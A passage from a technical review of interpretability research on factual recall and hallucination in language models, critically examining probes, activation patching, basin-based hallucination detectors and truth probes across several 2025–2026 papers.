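In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) measured a related gap when the model can see the options. They trained a probe to predict the correct option from the model's state and compared its accuracy with the model's. They describe the gap as widespread, but the probe and the model differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on tests of school science, medical research, and the science and social science parts of the exam collection MMLU, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

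This is compatible with models having hidden knowledge when they answer open questions. If the difficulty is in producing the answer, showing the model the options removes that difficulty, so the probe can add little.

The gap was about 20 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 29 points for Llama on questions about age stereotypes. Park and colleagues suggest that the models encode the correct answer but override it with a hasty one. The probes may also have learned how often certain answers are correct, which could let them outperform the model without detecting any knowledge it failed to use. About half of the stereotype questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes, trained on labelled questions of the same kind, chose it in 38% to 51%.

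A model can also miss a correct answer because it divides the answer's probability among several wordings. For example, it might give "New York" and "NYC" 20% each and "Boston" 25%. The correct answer has 40% in total, but the model outputs "Boston" if it always picks the most likely wording. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of such variants in Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion weights. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the correct answer already had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of the cases where the model answered wrongly, and this share rose with model size. *HACK* (2025) identifies more troubling cases, in which models give false answers with certainty despite holding the right knowledge.

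### One token short

If a model often fails when it begins an answer, supplying the beginning should help. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. On English questions with answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The share was between 40% and 50% for 13 of the models, including the two largest, which have 70 and 72 billion weights. Random first tokens made all the models less accurate.

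The first token also gives away information. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess "Paris" without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that began an answer of the same type and had about the same probability under the model. They ran this test only on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates.

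Both tokens usually changed the answer. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correct token changed it in 74% of cases and the wrong token in 78%. But the model continued the correct beginning more confidently than the wrong one in 67% of cases (chance would be 50%), and the other three models did so in 60% to 65%. The models evidently have some information about the right answer beyond what the first token supplies, but the preference is too weak to show that every corrected error reflects a stored fact. Some corrections must be guesses that the cue made easy.

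In the region account, the first token pushes the model into another region, from which it completes "Paris" almost automatically. In the lookup account, the token is an additional part of the cue. The preference for correct beginnings isn't evidence for one account over the other.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside the model at the same moment. They studied eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights and 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of facts about subjects of varying popularity. For each failure, they calculated the lead of the correct first token over its strongest competitor:

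lead = score of the correct token − score of the competitor

A negative lead means that the model chooses something else. The score of a token depends on how far the final state extends in the direction of its output vector. Ruscio and Thompson call this the token's *support*. They changed the final state h to

h′ = h + (T − h · u)u

where u is the direction of the correct token's output vector with length 1, and T is the support that correct answers typically have when the model succeeds.

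This change made the correct token win in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. It fails when the competitor's output vector points in a similar direction to the correct token's, because the change then raises both scores. For example, if the correct token's score rises from 8 to 11 and the competitor's from 10 to 11.5, the competitor still wins. Ruscio and Thompson could predict such failures from the geometry before making the change.

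High success rates here are weak evidence of knowledge, because the experimenter writes the correct token into the state, which would also work for a fact the model had never seen. A better test is whether the model then completes the answer. It did so in only 31% to 38% of the failures, which is broadly consistent with the results of Sok and colleagues.

Repetition can also give a common name an advantage over a rare one, whatever the question is. In the same experiments, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states of all questions and calculated which token this average favoured. It favoured the wrong answer over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, and its scores were higher for tokens that are common in ordinary text. But removing the direction most closely linked to frequency recovered the correct token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, little better than a random change. Removing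 a common competitor's advantage therefore usually isn't enough, and the correct answer needs more support.

### How much does the wording matter?

If a fact were a stable region in even the weakest sense, a model that can answer one wording of a question should be able to answer others. Researchers have tested models for this consistency since at least 2021, when Elazar and colleagues published a study of it in earlier language models.

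Calderon and colleagues found no sign that wording matters. They asked each question once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in a more natural form. None of their 104 statistical comparisons, which covered 13 models with and without thinking, showed a significant difference between the two.

These comparisons measure overall performance, which can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each wording, for an average of 80%. It may miss the same 20 questions both times, or a completely different 20, in which case it answers only 60 correctly in both wordings. The result does show that neither wording is harder in general, and that using natural questions does not by itself explain the gap between encoding and recall.

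Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly or incorrectly depending on how they were presented. They kept the question the same and varied only whether an instruction came first and whether the prompt said "Question:", "Q:" or "The answer is". Among 500 questions, between 18 and 45 per model got the correct answer in one format and the wrong first token in another. Llama-3.1-8B had 45 such questions, compared with 140 that it answered correctly in the standard format. Recall of a sizeable minority of the facts this model can produce therefore depends on prompt details unrelated to those facts.

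PopQA includes many obscure subjects, and the models were small. The share would therefore probably be lower for well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and for larger models, such as the OLMo-2-32B that Shi and colleagues tested.

The same model can answer a question correctly with one prompt and fail with another, so Ruscio and Thompson could search for the difference inside the model. They copied the state at the last position from the successful prompt into the failing one, at about three quarters of the network's depth, and let the remaining layers run. The correct first token then became the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. When they copied in a state from a different question, this happened in at most 12% of cases.

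By that depth, the successful and failing prompts have already produced states that contribute differently to the answer, which agrees with Rana's result that moves between centroids work late in the network. The difference is consistent with one format bringing the state into the right region and the other leaving it outside. A lookup that succeeded under one format and failed under the other would produce the same difference, because the copied state would contain the lookup's result.

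Copying only what the late feed-forward layers add also worked in 50% to 90% of cases, but in at most 10% when the donor was a different question. So in these models, the layers add something that helps the particular answer. Part of this may be support for answers of the right kind, which Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, since a different question can ask for a different kind of answer.

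### What a successful probe leaves open

Many claims that a model "knows" more than it outputs rest on probes, which can succeed by using information that the model never uses. For example, suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, and the later layers calculate the answer from the first alone. If the second is high whenever a person's name sounds Spanish, a probe can use it to predict "Argentina" fairly often, even though changing that number would not affect the model's output.

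The result also depends on the probe. Ruscio and Thompson used three methods to read the correct first token from the middle layers. The first scored the states against the output vectors, as Geva and colleagues did. The second translated each state into the form of a final state before scoring it. The third was a probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The correct token counted as readable if it scored higher than up to eight other answers to the same relation.

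By this standard, the first method could read the correct token in 23% to 42% of failures, the second in 33% to 43% and the third in 27% to 31%. A probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. The models' states therefore contain information about answers that the models fail to give. But all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures, so for most facts, whether the answer appears to be present depends on the method used.

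Readable answers seem to be harder to bring out than unreadable ones, which suggests that the model had not almost given them. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one in which the correct token trailed its competitor by about the same amount. Setting the support to its typical level worked less often for the readable failures, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight models. They regard these comparisons as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some of the records.

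Rana's experiments show a similar discrepancy just before the onset layer. The answers were already partly readable there, but moving states between centroids corrected almost no errors.

Ruscio and Thompson tested more directly whether the model uses what the probe reads. In failures where the probe could read the correct token, they removed the direction it read from. The token's score then fell a further 1.4 to 3.5 points behind its competitor's, while removing a random direction of the same size changed the gap by less than 0.1. If these results hold up after the records are checked, the later layers did use that information, but it was too weak to decide the answer.

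A failed probe doesn't prove that a fact is missing. Gekhman et al. and Park et al. used linear probes, which can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. A probe that reads the model's state at the end of the question also can't detect a fact that the model would reach only with a different wording of the question, or after a first token or a few sentences of thinking.

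## Are correct answers more stable than wrong ones?

When a model fails to give the correct answer, it usually gives a different one. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" 20 times. The model named the capital, Naypyidaw, three times. The other 17 times, it named a wrong city, such as Yangon, the country's largest.

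If only true answers had stable regions, or basins, researchers could detect a hallucination (a false answer presented as known) from the model's state alone. Liang and colleagues claim that known facts have basins and that a model hallucinates when its state is in none of them. Two papers from April 2026, one by Akarlar, instead describe hallucinations as basins that the model's state enters and does not easily leave.

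### Teaching a model 1,600 codes

It is hard to establish what a pretrained model knows, so Liang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B facts that it could not have met before. They gave each of 1,600 invented identifiers, such as E000836, a random five-digit code. During training they left the model's own weights alone and adjusted only *adapters*, small matrices that add a correction to a weight matrix:

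W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. B and A together contain only 32,768, because B has eight columns and A has eight rows.

The researchers placed adapters in the query and key matrices (which determine the positions attention heads read from), the value matrices (which determine what the heads copy), the feed-forward layers, or all of these. They trained each version on either a single template ("Q: What is E000836's code? A:") or 53 varied ones. Then they tested whether the model could recall the codes it had learned and whether it could still read off a code stated in the prompt. Without an adapter, it read off the stated code in more than 99% of cases.

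| Adapter in | One template: recall in that wording | One template: reading the prompt | Varied templates: recall | Varied templates: reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 100% | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 100% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Only the versions with feed-forward adapters could recall every code regardless of wording. Liang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers form the basins and that attention steers the state towards one of them. A lookup account, in which the feed-forward layers store pairs of identifiers and codes, predicts the same result. The comparison is also uneven, because feed-forward matrices are larger, so their adapters have several times as many adjustable weights.

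To measure how wide the basins are, the researchers added random noise to the input vectors while the model wrote a code. They report the noise in each dimension as a percentage of the input vector's length. Across all 2,048 dimensions, the total length of the noise is about √2048 ≈ 45 times as large, so "1%" noise is almost half as long as the vector itself. At that level, the feed-forward version trained on varied templates had an error rate of about 6%, compared with about 91% for the one trained on a single template. Varied training therefore makes recall more robust, but the test covered only codes the model had learned, so it doesn't show whether invented codes are any less stable.

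### When the prompt contradicts the weights

The researchers also gave the model prompts that stated a different code from the one it had learned. After training on a single template, the model never produced the learned code. It either repeated the code in the prompt or, often with feed-forward adapters, wrote something that matched neither code.

After varied training, the feed-forward versions ignored codes in the prompt, which Liang and colleagues call context deafness. They attribute this to basins so deep that the prompt can't pull the state out. A simpler explanation is that the training rewarded the model for ignoring everything except the identifier. Some of the varied templates began with irrelevant remarks about the weather or somebody's car, and none required the model to take a code from earlier text.

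When the two codes disagreed, the model's first digit matched the learned code in about 77% of cases, but by the fifth digit the match rate was close to chance. This fits poorly with the idea of a deep basin, which should return the sequence to the learned code after a disturbance. But the contradicting code stays in the prompt, so the disturbance continues throughout.

In this experiment, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities stayed flat while the digits went wrong, so it did not indicate these errors. Researchers often use this entropy, −Σ p log p, to measure a model's uncertainty. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens share it.

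### Distance to the nearest known fact

Liang and colleagues propose a different warning sign. For each learned identifier i, they average the final-layer states over several wordings of the question to get a centre mᵢ. The *margin* of a new question with state h is its distance to the nearest centre:

margin = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

Just before the model wrote the first digit, the margin averaged 22 for learned identifiers and 133 for identifiers that had not appeared in training, for which the model invented codes. The two groups' margins did not overlap. Entropy separated the groups less well, because it was near 0 for about 13% of the invented codes. An entropy threshold strict enough to catch every invented code would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct ones, while a margin threshold caught every invented code without rejecting any correct ones.

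They interpret the state for an unknown identifier as drifting outside the landscape of basins. But their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the margin only reflects whether the question has its own centre. All the learned identifiers, and only those, had one.

The paper also gives the *gap*, the distance to the second-nearest centre minus the distance to the nearest. For learned identifiers, the nearest centre was on average 22.0 away and the gap averaged 111.4. If the nearest centre is the identifier's own, the nearest centre of any other identifier was on average 22.0 + 111.4 = 133.4 away. For unlearned identifiers, the nearest centre was 133.1 away. So learned identifiers were no closer to other identifiers' centres than unlearned ones were.

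One control would be to average several wordings of a question about an unlearned identifier and add this centre to the list. If the margin for that identifier also fell to about 22, the fall would have nothing to do with knowledge.

However, a centre of its own doesn't guarantee a small margin. After training on a single template, the feed-forward version's margin separated learned from unlearned identifiers with an AUROC of 0.948 when there were 25 identifiers, but did worse than guessing, at 0.434, when there were 1,600. This is probably because rewording a question moved these models' states further than changing the identifier did, so a question was often far from its own average. The margin's AUROC of 0.993 after varied training, in a test with several kinds of prompts, therefore shows that different wordings of one question lie close together, but not that this happens only for facts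 the model has learned.

### The test on 196 real facts

Liang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, without any adapter, for 120 capitals, 40 official languages and 36 continents. It answered 149 of the 196 questions correctly. The margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy.

The researchers built centres only for the 149 questions that the model got right, using three wordings of each. To see how far this produces the result by itself, suppose that each state consists of a position for the question plus an independent deviation for the wording, with an average squared length of s². A question's own centre then contains a third of its own deviation and a third of each of the other two. If the tested wording is one of those three,

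(margin with an own centre)² ≈ ⅔ s²

A question that the model got wrong has to make do with the centre of another question. If D is the distance between the positions of the two questions,

(margin without an own centre)² ≈ D² + 4/3 s²

The second value is always larger, whether or not the model knows the answer. With s = 55 and D = 60, the formulas give margins of about 45 and 87, close to the reported averages of 44.7 for right answers and 87.5 for wrong ones. But s and D were chosen to fit those averages, so the agreement shows only that the procedure *could* produce the whole difference.

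The gap gives a more direct estimate. For correctly answered questions it averaged 36.2, so the nearest centre of a different question was about 44.7 + 36.2 = 80.9 away. Wrongly answered questions were 87.5 from their nearest centre. Excluding the questions' own centres shrinks the difference in margin from 42.8 to 6.6, so the choice of centres accounts for about 85% of it. The rest may be a real effect of knowledge, or known countries may lie closer together.

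The procedure makes a high score almost inevitable unless rewording a question moves the state further than asking a different question does. Building centres only for the 47 wrong answers would probably give those answers small margins and the right answers large ones, so the same method would flag the right answers as hallucinations. A fair test would either build a centre for every question or exclude each question's own centre.

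Liang and colleagues came close to this when they used only the centres for capitals. The margin then scored an AUROC of 0.528 on continents and 0.171 on languages. The score for languages means that the wrong answer was closer to the known capitals in 83% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. Entropy scored 1.000 on the same language questions. The margin scored 0.849 on the two relations together, although it failed on each separately. That can only come from differences between the two kinds of question, for example if one kind is both harder and further from the capitals.

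The researchers note that centres for capitals occupy a different part of the space from questions about languages. This explanation is sensible, but it means a large margin can indicate a new topic as easily as missing knowledge.

### Confident errors in larger models

The evidence against entropy is stronger because it doesn't depend on any centres. Liang and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion weights on general-knowledge questions and counted how many of the wrong answers had an entropy below 0.1. This happens when the top token's score leads the runner-up's by about 5 or more. If the leads on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ, and c is the lead required, the share of confident errors is

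C = exp(−c/Δ)

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the mean lead was 0.86 and the required lead was 5.5, which gives a calculated share of 0.2%. The measured share was 0.3%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the mean lead was 3.01 and the required lead was 4.75, which gives a calculated share of 21%. The measured share was about 20%.

The larger model got 68% of its answers right, compared with 18% for the smaller one, but the share of all questions that received a confident false answer rose from about 0.2% to 6%. A false answer can therefore be as settled as a true one at the output, even if something in the earlier states distinguishes them.

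### A basin around the default state

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) average a model's states at each layer over prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello". They treat this average as the model's default state at that layer and define the hallucination basin as a ball around it. A state that enters the ball should stay inside through the following layers, and the output should no longer depend on the prompt. A hallucination would then be fluent text that the model writes after its state has lost the details of the question.

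Their proof that states become trapped assumes that attention is spread almost evenly over the prompt. Each layer then multiplies the distance from the default by at most

L(1 + a + f)

plus a small error. L describes how much the final normalisation shrinks differences, and a and f describe how strongly the attention and feed-forward parts respond to a change in the state. States become trapped if this factor is below 1. The proof relies on L being below 1, but that isn't enough. With L = 0.9 and a = f = 0.5, for example, the factor is 1.8, and the distance can grow. The proof therefore assumes the contraction it is supposed to establish.

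The experiments also measure something different from what the definition describes. Cherukuri and Varshney replaced the default state with the average state of the true answers in a dataset and the average state of the false ones, and scored each new answer by which average was closer. The table gives the AUROC for short factual questions (HaluEval QA) and for common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), each at the model's best layer.

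| Model | Short factual questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | 0.944 |

According to Cherukuri and Varshney, misconceptions, such as those about what happens if you crack your knuckles, are hard to detect because the model retrieves them as confidently as correct answers, which makes the states for the two overlap. The three small models at the top of the table fit this explanation, but the two largest show the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-8B has no recognisable basin for short factual questions. The tests of the two largest models used only 1,000 examples each, so their scores are less certain.

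Some of the high scores may reflect superficial differences between the examples. On questions that require several facts, three models separated true from false examples perfectly at layer 1 or 3. A model can hardly have recalled and combined several facts that early, so the true and false examples probably differed in wording or length.

The best sign of a collapse into one region is that the states of false answers to factual questions were more tightly packed than those of true answers, which varied 1.8 to 10 times as much. The ratio was only 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries. But the paper's own theorem implies that the ratio should increase with the number of valid answers. A factual question has one valid answer and a summary has countless, so the ratio should have been higher for summaries.

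Cherukuri and Varshney also pushed the model's states towards the average state for false answers while it was writing. This made hallucinations more likely than pushes in random or perpendicular directions did, but they tested it on only five prompts. A push can also be effective without leading to a basin, as Rana's moves between answer centroids show.

### Is a false path harder to leave?

Akarlar looked for basins as the model generated a reply, rather than across its layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each of 61 prompts 20 times, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two true and two false replies. Because every attempt at a prompt used the same text, the model's state before the first new token was also the same, and only the random choice of that token could separate the replies. Most of the 27 prompts contained a false premise or asked about something invented, and only four were ordinary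 factual questions like the one about Myanmar.

For eight of these prompts, Akarlar saved the model's states from true and false replies. Akarlar then ran the model again, replaced one layer's state at the first generated token with the state from a reply of the other kind, and let the model continue. Inserting a state from a false reply turned a true reply false in up to 87.5% of 24 trials, with the peak at layer 20. Inserting a state from a true reply corrected a false reply in at most 33.3% of trials, with the peak at layer 24. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that the basin of the false answer is easy to enter and hard to leave.

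The same asymmetry could arise because the prompts tend to produce false answers. When Akarlar sampled them again without changing anything, only 10.4% of the replies were true. Suppose replacing a state only makes the model start its answer afresh, and the model gives the false answer, "Yangon", 85% of the time and the true one, "Naypyidaw", 15%. A true reply would then turn false in 85% of cases and a false reply would turn true in 15%, even though neither answer has a basin.

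The controls can't rule out that almost any disruption would turn a true reply false, because they cover only corrections. States from an unrelated prompt corrected 12.5% of false replies, about as many as sampling again did, so the matching true state may have a specific effect. But nobody inserted an unrelated state into a true reply. Inserting the false state made true replies false in more than half the trials at every layer, including the first, as one would expect if almost any disruption were enough.

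Akarlar also reports that correction takes sustained intervention. At layer 20, replacing the state at one token corrected the false reply in 3 of 24 trials (12.5%), and replacing it at four successive tokens did so in 8 of 24 (33.3%). But in two other parts of the study, the same one-token replacement produced 5 and 7 corrections, so chance could explain most of the increase.

Replacing a state doesn't erase the words already written, so those words may also keep the reply from changing direction, as they may have in Finlayson and colleagues' refusal experiment. Akarlar acknowledges that the experiment measures the consequences of the first choice rather than the choice itself. A more informative comparison would use questions that the model answers correctly as often as incorrectly, so that neither kind of answer has the advantage of being the usual one.

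### Three uses of the word "basin"

The three papers seem to contradict one another, but they use the same word for different things.

| | What the basin surrounds | Where the researchers look | What counts as being in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | The average state of one known question | The final layer, before the answer begins | A short distance to the nearest centre |
| Cherukuri and Varshney | The default state by definition, the average false answer in the tests | Every layer | A shorter distance to that average than to the average true answer |
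| Akarlar | A true or a false reply | Successive tokens | Resistance to a replaced state |

A "Yangon" reply could at the same time be far from the centre of every correctly answered question, close to the average false answer, and hard to redirect. So the claim that hallucinations lack basins and the claim that they have them can both be true.

Liang and colleagues report some of both. They followed the model's states as it wrote invented codes for 60 unlearned identifiers. In 31 cases the state moved into the basin of a learned identifier, and in the other 29 it kept wandering. Entropy averaged 0.16 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. This would mean that about half of these errors came from entering the wrong basin, and the rest from having no basin to enter. The researchers drew this distinction partly from a two-dimensional picture of the states, which can distort distances.

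None of the papers compares how true and false answers recover from the same disturbance inside the network. An experimenter could pair a true answer with a false one of equal probability, shift the network's internal state for each by the same amount in the same layer, and measure how much of each shift remains. This would test whether correct answers are more stable in the sense relevant to attractors, which is recovery from a disturbance.

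### Do the states reflect truth or recall?

Invented codes are an easy kind of hallucination to detect because the model has learned nothing about the identifier. With "Yangon", the model has learned a real link between the city and Myanmar. Cheang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction and argue that the second kind of error arises in much the same way as a correct answer, with the model recalling a strong association from its training. They found that the internal states behind such errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers, while errors without any learned association form a separate group. On this view, internal states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, so a detector that catches invented codes could easily miss "Yangon".

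Truth probes seem to show the opposite. Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models simple statements, half of them false, such as that a city is in a certain country. A single direction in the state space separated true statements from false ones, and the same direction also worked for statements about other subjects. Moving states along this direction could also make a model treat a false statement as true.

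A model usually assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones. If the true answer, such as "Naypyidaw", is also the more probable one in most training examples, a truth probe could learn to detect either property. To test this, Marks and Tegmark included text that was probable or improbable without being true or false. Probes trained on that text transferred poorly to true and false statements, which suggested that truth probes detect more than probability. But the probability of a piece of text is different from how much more probable a model considers one answer than another.

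### The answer that the model finds likelier

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) centres on that preference. It defines an *answer basin* as the set of all continuations that give the same answer, such as "Yangon", "It is Yangon" and "Yangon, the largest city". This fourth use of "basin" doesn't refer to a region of states or any kind of pull. The basin's *mass* is the total probability of its continuations. If all 17 wrong replies about Myanmar had been "Yangon", the "Yangon" basin would have a mass of about 0.85 and the "Naypyidaw" basin about 0.15.

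The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, a direction in its states should reflect how concentrated the masses are:

concentration = Σ mass²

For Myanmar, the concentration would be 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an even split between two answers. After an answer, another direction should reflect how much probability that answer has. Neither direction depends on which answer is true, so the concentration would still be 0.75 if "Naypyidaw" had the larger probability.

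Yu and colleagues tested both parts in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They used a probe at the end of the prompt to predict which of two questions had the more concentrated answers. On arithmetic problems and on questions about social bias and safety, the probe was right in 63% to 78% of cases, which is a moderate signal.

In a more revealing experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers, using two sets of accurately labeled examples. The model strongly preferred the correct answer to the questions in the first set and a wrong answer to those in the second. The probes were then tested on the same new questions and compared with a baseline that picks the answer whose tokens are most probable on average. Probes trained on the first set chose the correct answer more often than the baseline, while those trained on the second did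 worse than it. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

A probe that had found a direction for truth should have worked after training on either set. In the second set, the correct answer was always the less likely one, so a probe could succeed there by picking the answer to which the model assigns the lower probability. That probe would then pick wrong answers on questions the model gets right.

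The researchers also trained probes without any correct answers. The probes saw pairs of wrong answers and learned which one the model preferred. They still chose the correct answer to most new science questions:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

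These probes learned to recognise the model's preference, which is usually correct on these questions. They can't have learned to recognise truth, because no example contained a true statement. This is strong evidence that a successful truth probe may be detecting the model's preference instead.

It doesn't prove that models have no separate representation of truth. When a model strongly favors a wrong answer, it often hasn't learned the right one. Its states may then contain no information about the truth, so a probe can learn only which answer the model favors. A better test would use questions that the model answers wrongly in one wording and correctly in another.

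The same reversal appears when researchers try to change the answer. Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between the state after a correct answer and the state after a wrong one, then added this vector to Gemma-3-4B's states. Whichever answer was already more likely gained more probability, even when it was wrong.

The vector seems to strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Suppose it raised the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the power 1.5. "Yangon" would go from 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 times as likely as "Naypyidaw" to about 13.5 times as likely. An attempt to make the model more truthful would then have made its error more stable. Rana's moves avoided this problem because each one led from one particular answer to another, but this required Rana to know the right answer.

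The steering experiment covered only questions about social bias and safety in one model, so applying its result to capitals is conjecture. Most of the other tests used multiple-choice questions, for which the researchers calculated an answer's mass from the probability of its letter. For open questions, they would have to sample many replies and decide which ones give the same answer.

### Recognising a name

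A model can also decline to answer, which neither a lookup nor a basin explains by itself. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar names, such as those of films, cities and athletes, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions about well-known subjects, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about subjects that don't exist.

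Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same 2025 study as the Dallas experiment. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore hallucinate when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write.

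This account explains an observation that the basin account doesn't. Before Liang and colleagues added any adapters, Qwen2.5-3B correctly declined to give codes for unknown identifiers. With any of the adapters, it invented codes. An unlearned identifier has no basin in either case, so the absence of a basin can't explain why the model hallucinates. Training on thousands of questions that all had an answer may have weakened the model's tendency to decline.

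Recognising a name doesn't indicate which answer the model will give. Myanmar is familiar to any of these models, so such features would let the model answer "Yangon" as easily as "Naypyidaw".

### How a misconception becomes stable

In an associative memory, an answer's stability depends on how far its score exceeds those of competing answers, not on whether it is true. Yangon was the capital of Myanmar until the mid-2000s, and many older texts say so, which strengthens the link between "Yangon" and the cue "capital of Myanmar". Suppose "Yangon" scores 5 for that cue and "Naypyidaw" scores 2. If a change in wording or a small disturbance shifted each score by 1, "Yangon" would still be ahead. If later texts reversed the scores, "Naypyidaw" would be just as stable.

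The region account leads to the same conclusion. Rana's centroids group questions by the answer a model gives, so the question about the capital would lie near "What is the largest city in Myanmar?", whose right answer is "Yangon". If the list of known facts included the largest city, the false answer about the capital could have a small margin and pass as knowledge.

Liang and colleagues accept that a misconception can come from a "well-formed (but misleading) basin". This limits their claim that hallucinations have no basin to errors about things the model never learned. On TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-3B answered only 59 of 817 questions correctly, the margin scored 0.858, but part of this score again comes from the procedure, because they built the centres from those 59 correct answers.

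Correct answers may still be more stable on average, because for most well-known facts, texts repeat the true version most often. This would fit the link Shi and colleagues found between steady states and consistent accuracy. But the advantage depends on the training text and can disappear where a mistake is common or a fact has changed.

A model that usually gives a false answer can still sometimes give the true one. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced "Naypyidaw" three times, so it had some access to the fact. By contrast, a prompt that began by stating that Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote* led to a false continuation in all 20 of Akarlar's attempts, while one that began "Most people believe Istanbul is" led to a correct one in 19. The first prompt presents the falsehood as settled and the second hints that the belief is mistaken, so how often a model continues a falsehood also depends on how the prompt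 introduces it.
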